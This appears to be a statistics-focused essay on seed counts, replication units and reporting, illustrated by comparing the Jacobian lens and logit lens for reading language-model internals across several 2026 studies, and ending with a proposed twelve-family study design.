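With s = 0.2 and Δ = 0.3, the formula gives four seeds, but it treats s as exactly known. A t-test, which estimates s from the data, needs about six. An s estimated from a ten-seed pilot could be too high or too low by the factors in the last row of the table, so the number of seeds needed could be anywhere from half to three times the calculated number.

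### When every seed agrees

A simpler rule is to check only whether the same method wins under every seed. *F02 — Seed Variance*, one of Mechanistic Validity's tests for claims about a model's internal circuits, calls a comparison "seed-robust" if the difference has the same sign for all K seeds, with K = 20 by default.

If two readouts don't truly differ, K independent seeds will all favor the same one with probability 2^(1−K). That is one in four for three seeds and about one in 500,000 for twenty. A rule that requires all seeds to agree is therefore easier to pass by chance with fewer seeds.

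When the difference is real, the rule also becomes harder to pass as seeds are added. In the worked example, a new seed favours the better lens with probability 0.93. Three seeds would all favour it 81 percent of the time, ten seeds half the time and twenty only a quarter of the time. Under the guidance, anything short of full agreement is a sign that the difference isn't meaningful. But 19 wins out of 20 imply a win probability of at least 0.78, which is much better evidence than three out of three. It makes more sense to report the number of wins with its interval.

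What agreement across seeds shows also depends on what the seeds change. In this framework, each seed selects a subset of prompts from one larger collection, and the model stays the same. Agreement then shows that the result doesn't depend on which subset the researcher used. If the subsets overlap heavily, their results will agree even when the whole collection is unrepresentative. Their agreement also isn't evidence about new fits or models.

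Davide and Collovà point out that the J-lens did better in every band of layers on Minerva-7B. Those bands share a model, a fit and a set of prompts, so they don't count as separate seeds.

*EVAF* (2026), a protocol for testing what language models retain after updates to their weights, ran its main comparisons with four or five seeds on two small models. Its claims across four models rest on one seed per model and on every sign being the same. Changing the model and the seed together does test whether a result holds across both. But if either sign were equally likely, four models would all agree one time in eight, and several signs from the same model aren't independent evidence.

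### More seeds or more prompts

The audit *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, October 2026) measured the separate sources of noise in one comparison and worked out what it would take to reduce each. It used agents trained in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent had 32 moves to pick up a red ball on a 7 × 7 map and saw only a small area in front of it. One type of agent had a memory (an LSTM network), and the other didn't.

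In an earlier pilot with three seeds, the agent with memory led by 17 to 42 percentage points. The audit trained both types of agent under the same 30 seeds and tested each run on 64 maps. It then replayed the trained agents three more times, because they choose their moves partly at random. The average gap was 25 points. The agent with memory was ahead under 29 seeds and tied under one.

Reveron-Fonseca's model has the same parts as the one for lenses, with maps in place of prompts and an extra term for the randomness of each replay. It gives these numbers of paired seeds for 80 percent power on the 64 maps, with one evaluation per run:

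| True gap | Seeds, final success rate | Seeds, "learned the task" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 points | 43 | 369 |

The estimate of 3 seeds is too low because the calculation treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test would need about five seeds, and the sign-flip test that the audit uses later can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three. The correction hardly matters for the larger seed counts.

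The yes/no verdict in the second column needs many more seeds because it discards information and depends heavily on luck in the replays. Replaying the same trained agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Three evaluations per run would cut the seeds needed for the verdict from 93 to 46, but those needed for the final success rate only from 11 to 9, since most of the variation in that rate comes from the training seed.

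For a claim about the same 64 maps, 21 seeds are enough to estimate the gap to within 5 points. For a claim about maps in general, Reveron-Fonseca calculates that 178 seeds are necessary, because variation between maps accounts for most of the allowed error and more seeds don't reduce it. By the same formula, doubling the maps to 128 would bring the requirement below 40 seeds. For the success rate of the agent without memory, 64 maps are too few with any number of seeds, and at least 140 would be needed.

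Prompts play the same role in a lens study. If the lead varies a lot between prompts and little between fits, adding 20 prompts may reduce the uncertainty more than adding 20 fits. A small pilot that varies both can show which source of variation is larger. The audit's figures come from one task and very small networks, so they can't be used to estimate these variations for lenses.

A well-replicated gap can still have a different cause from the one researchers assume. In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca gave the current move number to an agent of equal size without memory. On new maps, this agent came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the move number. Running more seeds of the original comparison would not have revealed this.

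### How many seeds are enough

The most common argument for using few seeds is that more would take too much compute. This argument is strong in pretraining, where one more seed can mean training a whole new model, but weak for the J-lens, where ten small fits take little more compute than one large one. In either case, limited compute doesn't make one seed more informative, so it is a reason to make a narrower claim.

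A better argument is that large effects need few seeds. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a small diffusion model, using three seeds for each. The worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one on every measure. On accuracy, the gap between those two runs was at least 3.3 percentage points, and the averages differed by 4.2 to 5.0. Yet an exact two-sided rank test on six unpaired runs, three per method, can't give a p-value below 0.10. The paper rightly explains that 0.10 is this minimum and not a null result.

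The complete separation is good evidence. A t-test could give a much smaller p-value by using the size of the margin, but it assumes that seed effects follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that. For example, a method that fails badly under one seed in ten would usually look stable across three seeds. A fourth seed per method would have lowered the smallest possible p-value of the exact test to 0.03.

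Developers of public models often release weights from only one pretraining seed. For someone choosing a lens for Llama-3.1-8B, the seed isn't a source of error, because the choice only has to hold for the released weights. Much practical lens work is of this kind. But prompts and lens fitting still add uncertainty, and a result from one seed doesn't support a claim about language models in general.

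Some psychologists defend small samples because they want to know how a process works within an individual and regard population averages as secondary. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes their tradition of testing a few individuals very thoroughly and treating each as a complete experiment. Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, which shows how quickly people forget memorised material, came from this tradition. The approach works well when individuals are alike in the relevant respect. Researchers who apply it to seeds need to establish that the seeds are alike in that respect, and existing measurements show that they are for some outcomes but not for others.

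Psarou and colleagues conclude that a study should use either one animal or at least five. They are replying to a proposal to test three animals and accept the result that most of them show. The majority result is misleading in 2.8 percent of studies if 10 percent of animals are atypical, and in 10.4 percent if 20 percent are. The proposal therefore works only when researchers already know that the effect is very common.

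Psarou and colleagues also calculate lower bounds like the ones above, slightly reduced because each animal's test can be a false positive. If two out of two animals test positive, the typicality is at least 18 percent, and if two out of three do, it is at least 9 percent. When all animals test positive, it takes at least five to put the bound above 50 percent. They conclude that a second or third animal adds too little to justify its use.

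This reasoning only partly applies to seeds. The bounds are just as weak, but a second fit harms nobody and can reveal instability that one fit can't. If 20 percent of seeds give the opposite result, three seeds will include a disagreement 48 percent of the time. So three seeds are worth running as a check for instability, as long as the researcher doesn't present their agreement as proof of stability.

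### Reporting a few seeds as a few seeds

*Phantom Gains* is a good model for such reporting. Xu and colleagues compared two methods in which a language model trains on its own answers. STaR keeps the correct answers, while the majority-vote method keeps those that match the model's most common answer. For each run, they divided the number of problems the model stopped solving by the number it started solving. A ratio above 1 means the model lost more problems than it gained.

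| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 0.55 | 1.53 | 1.33 |

The majority-vote method looked less harmful with the first seed alone, but the other two seeds reversed the order. Pooling the problems from those two seeds in one test gave p = 0.0076, but Xu and colleagues decline to use this value as evidence. The test treats the problems as the sample and the two seeds as fixed, so it can't show what would happen with a new seed.

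The claim is only that the majority-vote method's design doesn't determine its outcome, since the same method and data produced ratios both above and below 1. This is a claim about what can happen, so a few seeds can support it. The ratios are imprecise because they come from only 175 problems. But the method's accuracy also rose under one seed and fell under the other two, and on a second benchmark it rose under two seeds and fell under one.

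One of their conclusions is slightly stronger than three seeds can support. A reinforcement-learning version of the majority-vote method collapsed into endless repetition under all three seeds, after one, two and three updates. They attribute the collapse to the configuration and only its timing to the seed. These results rule out a rare accident, because a 10 percent risk would produce three collapses in only one study in a thousand. But the lower bound on the probability of collapse is only 37 percent.

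*Surrogate Fidelity* shows how to report a single seed. An extension of its main analysis uses the logit lens to measure, layer by layer, how much open models agree about which parts of a prompt matter. To check whether the choice of lens affected the results, the researchers repeated the analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts. They call the check exploratory because it uses one seed, few layers and a different training budget for each model. They conclude that it doesn't suggest a significant impact, which is a weaker claim than saying the lenses are equivalent. The intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't capture variation between tuned lenses trained with different seeds.

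## A worked case: the Jacobian lens against the logit lens

Most published comparisons of the J-lens with the logit lens use one fitted J-lens per model. They also use different models, targets and rank summaries, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) tested whether Anthropic's findings replicate on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Anthropic invited the review and shared an early draft, but Nanda works at Google DeepMind and wrote new test prompts. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to text-only language models and used both lenses to find which object a model recognised in each part of a picture. The table lists these two comparisons and five others.

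| Comparison | Models | Target | Test material | Data for each J-lens | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5 | Unspoken concept; next token | Six prompt sets; ordinary text | 1,000 sequences | Area under pass@k at the best layer; KL divergence and top-token agreement |
| *The Jacobian lens* | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Unspoken concept | The same six prompt sets | 100 Wikipedia texts | Area under pass@k at the best layer; win share by layer |
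| GPT-2 post | GPT-2 small and medium | Next token; later tokens | 60 prompts | 30 sequences, then 150 | Median rank by layer; log-probability |
| *JLence* | Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 7B), Gemma-2 (2b, 9b) | Next token | One two-step question; a test of next-token agreement | A small sample of general text | Rank by layer; top-token agreement |
| Nanda | Qwen3.6-27B | Unspoken concept | New prompt sets | 25 sequences | Harmonic mean rank |
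| Lee and colleagues | GLM-5.2, Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B) | Object in a picture | 12 photographs in the main control | 23 images | Which of two words scores higher |
| *Silent Dissent* | Two Qwen models, Llama, Gemma | Unspoken entity | Facts disputed by other agents | 100 Wikipedia texts for Gemma, public lenses for the rest | pass@100 minus a control |

Gurnee and colleagues also tried other fitting recipes and corpus sizes, and the GPT-2 post reports several refits of the lens. The other comparisons use a single main fit per model.

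### Concepts the model doesn't say

The six prompt sets from Gurnee and colleagues cover multi-step questions, word associations, translation, order of operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. The J-lens did best on all six, beating the logit lens modestly on multi-step questions and word associations and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry because it predicts the next token, which in those two sets was a full stop or a line break at the chosen position.

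The J-lens's advantage is mostly in earlier layers. Between about 38 and 58 percent of the model's depth, it began to detect the concepts while the logit lens mostly didn't. From about 62 percent, the logit lens began to detect them too, and the two readouts converged. A score based on the best layer partly hides this advantage because it doesn't measure how early a lens detects the concept.

*The Jacobian lens* used the same prompts on Qwen3.5-0.8B, with these areas:

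| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 | 0.349 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 | 0.396 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.530 | 0.262 | 0.268 |
| Translation | 0.484 | 0.265 | 0.219 |
| Associations | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

The J-lens scores higher on all six sets, but both lenses score low on the last two. If the curves end at k = 1,000, and any rank beyond 1,000 is counted as 1,000, the J-lens's lead corresponds to ranks about six times better on multi-step questions. On poetry, it corresponds to ranks about 6 percent better, which is no practical advantage.

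A sign test on six wins out of six gives p = 0.031, and without the two sets near zero it gives p = 0.125. Both values assume that the sets are independent, although they share a model and a fitted lens. The prompts are the same as Anthropic's, so the result doesn't add six new sets to Anthropic's six. The result is good evidence that the finding on those prompts carries over to a second, much smaller model.

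The J-lens's win share is less impressive than the areas, peaking at 59.5 percent at layer 17. Even if the author had chosen that layer in advance, this share would need about 120 untied concepts to differ significantly from one half. A lens can win only slightly more than half the concepts at its best layer and still have a much larger area if its wins are large or occur at different layers for different prompts.

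Nanda got mixed results on Qwen3.6-27B. The translation and misspelling findings replicated. The scores for associations were poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because each prompt allowed only one correct answer and related words ranked high. That may be right, but Nanda made this judgement after seeing the scores. Multi-step questions showed a weak effect, with a complication described below, and the poetry and arithmetic findings did not replicate.

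Nanda suggests that the failures came from experimental error or a less capable model. The second explanation is hard to believe for arithmetic, because the J-lens's largest lead on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about a thirtieth as many parameters, was on order of operations. The difference could come from the new prompts or from the summary statistic. The harmonic mean rank is 1 divided by the mean reciprocal rank, so it too depends mostly on the best ranks and can barely change when a rank improves from 5,000 to 50, even though that improvement would raise the area.

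The picture tests show the clearest difference between models. On GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues found that the J-lens gave "dog" for the parts of a picture showing a dog from layer 12 of 78, while the logit lens gave "grass" until the middle layers. Comparing two words favours whichever one a lens ranks higher in general, so they controlled for this by measuring how often "dog" beat "cat" on pictures of dogs and subtracting how often it did so on pictures of cats. The J-lens distinguished the animals at every depth, but the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50.

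On the three Qwen3 models, the J-lens signal was weak and the logit lens did better in late layers. Lee and colleagues don't attribute this to size, because the models also differ in family and in how the image module was trained. Their lens also differs from Anthropic's because they averaged its derivatives over images instead of ordinary text.

### The next token

The J-lens was the worst next-token predictor in Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Sonnet 4.5, and it also did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. Its median rank there was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

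On GPT-2 medium, the post reports that the J-lens beats the logit lens at only the first of 23 layers. But the ranks it gives for that layer are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, and lower is better, so the J-lens loses there too. Either the two ranks are swapped or the count should be 0 of 23.

The author tried several changes that might have helped the J-lens. Fitted on 150 sequences instead of 30, it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. The author also tested the effect of token frequency. Under both lenses, GPT-2 adds a fixed, token-specific amount to each token's score, and this amount had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens, and the logit lens still did better at all 11 layers.

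The last of those numbers, the J-lens's median rank of 40,992, is much worse than chance. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a random readout would have a median rank of about 25,000. The J-lens was therefore pushing the correct tokens down. It may have been favouring rare tokens, since the correct tokens here are GPT-2's own predictions, and many of those are common words.

When the author kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in J and set the rest to zero, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. This apparent reversal doesn't show that the lens uses information from the prompt, because a lens that always ranks commas first will often rank the next token well. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all of them were filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries belonged to two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are known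 to be extremely large.

The results in *JLence* instead favor the J-lens. On its question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" entered the top 100 between 12 and 26 layers earlier under the J-lens in all four models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11 and 61 by layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it between 50,000 and 120,000 in the middle of the network. These gaps are large, but they come from one prompt. A blog post by Apolo reports a similar result for "France" on Qwen2.5, including when the question was in Russian. The post used the same kind of question on the same family of models, so it mainly confirms that the method can be rebuilt from its description.

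*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched as often as the J-lens or more often in the middle layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens matched 10.7 percent of the time at layer 19, against 2.7 percent for the logit lens. On Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens matched 11 to 14 percent of the time in layers 19 to 26, against 6 to 8 percent for the logit lens, but in later layers the logit lens matched more often.

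There is only weak evidence that the J-lens wins once a model is large enough. The reversal within the Qwen family rests on one model of each size, and the J-lens did worst on Sonnet 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's large commercial models.

Part of the conflict with the Sonnet 4.5 results may come from the choice of measure. Suppose lens A gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at one position in ten and 0.0001 at the other nine. Lens B gives it 0.05 everywhere and always ranks some other token higher. Lens A has better top-token agreement, at 10 percent against zero. But its average log-probability penalty is 8.3, against 3.0 for lens B, because the penalty is large when the correct token gets a probability near zero. KL divergence behaves similarly. However, Gurnee and colleagues measured both top-token agreement and KL divergence, and they call the J-lens the worst predictor overall,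 so the measure probably doesn't explain the whole conflict.

### Tokens further ahead

The GPT-2 post also scored the lenses on the five tokens after each position in the text. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens scored 8 to 9 nats below the logit lens on each of the five. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a deficit of 8 nats means the J-lens gave the correct token a probability about 3,000 times lower.

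This is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's results than the loss on next tokens is. Most of the J-lens's advantage seems to come from averaging over later positions. Nanda points out that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the lens restricted to the current position outperformed the logit lens only mildly.

With a deficit of 8 nats, the J-lens probably did worse than a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary, which would have a penalty of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. The J-lens could trail by 8 nats and still do better than that only if the logit lens had a penalty below 2.8 nats, which means a typical probability above 6 percent for the correct token. That is very unlikely for a word five places ahead. The J-lens was probably putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens, and ranks would show whether the correct token was just below those or near the bottom of the list.

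There are at least three possible explanations, and they could all be partly right.

**The fit may be poor.** Leaving out the first positions of each sequence lowered the J-lens's average median rank in early layers from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32. The rank was still improving at the last setting, so the lens may not have been at its best. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobians can have extreme values and tested versions that leave out unusual positions.

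The author checked the code by setting J to the identity and by comparing derivatives with the effects of small changes to the network. These checks don't show whether the average uses the right layers and positions. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* once used the input of each block instead of its output, and the resulting lens still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published one. Only a comparison with a published lens revealed the mistake.

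**GPT-2 may be unusual.** The J-lens is meant to correct for directions that change between layers, so it has less to correct in a model where they change little. The GPT-2 post acknowledges that the logit lens is unusually strong on GPT-2. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the logit lens fails entirely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The LessWrong post *small models have a global workspace* argues that the kind of content the J-lens reads depends on modern pretraining, not size. Its cleanest example is a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. If that's correct, the J-lens could do badly on every size of GPT-2 and well on small recent models.

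The next word in a particular text may be the wrong target for the J-lens. The lens reads general tendencies, while many next words are function words such as "of" and "the".

The deficits for later tokens were smaller on GPT-2 medium (5.0, 6.8, 7.2, 7.2 and 7.3 nats) than on GPT-2 small (8 to 9 nats). These numbers don't support the post's claim that its results on medium are evidence that the problem grows with scale. The deficit grew with distance, mostly between the first token and the second.

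### Removing and swapping concepts

Ranks measure what a lens can read, but not whether the model uses the lens's direction for a concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing each lens's direction for the unspoken concept from the activation. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. They also swapped one concept's direction for another's. In models of three sizes, this produced the matching new answer more often with the J-lens than with the other lenses.

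The swaps are better evidence than the removals because a swap succeeds only if one particular new answer appears. A large change in the output after a direction is removed could mean that the removal does general damage.

Nanda found a problem with swaps on Qwen3.6-27B. Swapping the final answer (such as Paris) always worked better than swapping the intermediate (France). If the two directions are similar, swapping France may work only because it also changes Paris. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation there. Nanda suspects that the Qwen questions were too easy to need a separate intermediate step.

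Lee and colleagues report the most lopsided result. They added the J-lens direction for "cat" to the parts of a picture that showed a dog. In GLM-5.2, "cat" then overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, while the logit lens's direction changed the answer in at most one. The 24 trials are 12 pictures at two layers each, so the sample size is 12, but the difference is still clear. In the three Qwen3 models, the J-lens directions changed at most 1 of 12 answers at any strength, even though those models named the animals correctly.

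*JLence* swapped France for China in three models, which then gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. It didn't try the same swap with logit lens directions, so this result doesn't show which lens is better. Davide and Collovà did compare removals with the two lenses on Minerva-7B, and the results split three to two.

### Which disagreements are real

The best-known disagreement over the Jacobian lens is between the GPT-2 post and Anthropic, and their results are mostly compatible. Their next-token results agree, and the GPT-2 post didn't test unspoken concepts. The number of texts used to fit the lens probably matters little, since the lens beat its rivals on Sonnet 4.5 when fitted on 10 sequences and lost on GPT-2 when fitted on 150.

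Some conflicts remain after allowing for the target:

- The J-lens matches the model's next token more often in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b, but is the worst predictor on Sonnet 4.5.
- It fails on later tokens in GPT-2, although later tokens seem to be the source of its advantage on Sonnet 4.5.
- It reads objects in pictures well in GLM-5.2 and poorly in three Qwen3 models.
- It did well on order of operations in Qwen3.5-0.8B, but Nanda's arithmetic test failed on Qwen3.6-27B.

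The last conflict is the easiest to investigate. Anthropic has released its prompts, and the public collection *jspace lenses* includes a J-lens for Qwen3.6-27B fitted on 100 texts. Running those prompts through that lens would show whether the failure came from the new prompts, the old fit or the model.

The next table gives the unit of replication for each comparison, the strongest claim it supports and the cheapest run that would strengthen it.

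| Comparison | Unit | Strongest claim | Cheapest added run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Prompt | On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens is better at these unspoken concepts and worse at next tokens | Ten fits on separate batches of 100 sequences |
| *The Jacobian lens* | Prompt | On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the J-lens is better on four of the six prompt sets | Wins, losses and ties for each set, with control tokens and no new fit |
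| GPT-2 post | Prompt | On GPT-2 small, several J-lens fits are worse at next tokens | Unspoken concepts that GPT-2 can work out, read with the existing lenses |
| *JLence* | Prompt (only one for "Paris") | On this question, the J-lens finds "Paris" earlier in four models | Fifty more two-step questions |
| Nanda | Prompt | Anthropic's translation and misspelling results hold on Qwen3.6-27B | Anthropic's prompts with the public lens |
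| Lee and colleagues | Picture | On GLM-5.2, the J-lens direction is better for reading and changing a few kinds of object | More pictures on one Qwen3 model, with a J-lens fitted on text |
| *Silent Dissent* | Entity | The J-lens gets more unspoken entities into the top 100 in some of these models | Next tokens, read from the same activations |

Even the comparisons across several models cover at most four models, from two or three families, which is too few to support a claim about language models in general.

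### A paired design across models

A study could settle the question by scoring both lenses on both kinds of target, using the same activations. For each prompt, the researcher would record the J-lens's lead over the logit lens on the unspoken concept and on the next token. If the choice of target explains the published disagreement, the lead on the unspoken concept should usually be positive, and it should be larger than the lead on the next token in nearly every model.

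The unit of replication for the main test would be the model family. The table shows in how many families the J-lens must outperform the logit lens to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided sign test, and the test's power if the J-lens is truly better in 90 or 80 percent of families.

| Families | Wins needed | Power at 90% | Power at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 53% | 26% |
| 9 | 8 | 77% | 44% |
| 12 | 10 | 89% | 56% |
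| 20 | 15 | 99% | 80% |

Twelve families is a reasonable compromise. Public lenses already cover some of them. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has fits for eight models, and *jacobian lens* is a folder of fits made with Anthropic's code. *jspace lenses* covers five models, but four are versions of Gemma 4, so it counts as two families. The public fits also use different numbers of texts, so the study should fit its own lenses and use the public ones to check for coding errors.

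The steps would be:

1. **Choose the models.** Take one from each of 12 families, including GPT-2 and at least one model on which the logit lens is known to fail.
2. **Choose the prompts.** Start from Anthropic's six sets and add new ones, with about 200 prompts per model. Keep only prompts that the model answers correctly without writing out its reasoning, and decide this before looking at any readout. The concept and the next token must be different single tokens, each with a control token of the same kind and similar frequency.
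3. **Fit the lenses.** For each model, fit ten J-lenses on separate batches of 25 sequences from one shared corpus, with the same target layer and the same skipped positions. Use the average of the ten matrices for the main result, and the ten separate lenses to measure how much the lead depends on the fitting texts.
4. **Fix the layers.** Use 38 to 92 percent of each model's depth, the range from Anthropic's work, and leave out any layer where the lenses must agree.
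5. **Score each prompt.** At each layer, take log(control rank) − log(target rank) for each lens and subtract the logit lens's value from the J-lens's. Average the differences over the layers, which leaves one number per prompt for each target.
6. **Test.** Average over prompts within each model and run the sign test over the 12 families, with one test for the unspoken concept and one for the difference between the two leads. Apply Holm's correction to the two p-values. Report each model's lead separately, with an interval that covers both prompts and fits.

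The compute required is manageable. At the rate He and colleagues reported for a nine-billion-parameter model, 250 texts for each of 12 models that size would take about 330 GPU-hours, and many of the models could be smaller.

A side study could separate the effect of a model's size from that of its age. It would run the same steps on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and on recent models of similar sizes. If the J-lens loses on unspoken concepts at every size of GPT-2 but wins on the recent small models, pretraining is the more likely explanation. If it wins on GPT-2 as well, the failed replication probably resulted from testing next tokens. A single family of recent models would not be enough, because any difference from GPT-2 could be specific to that family.
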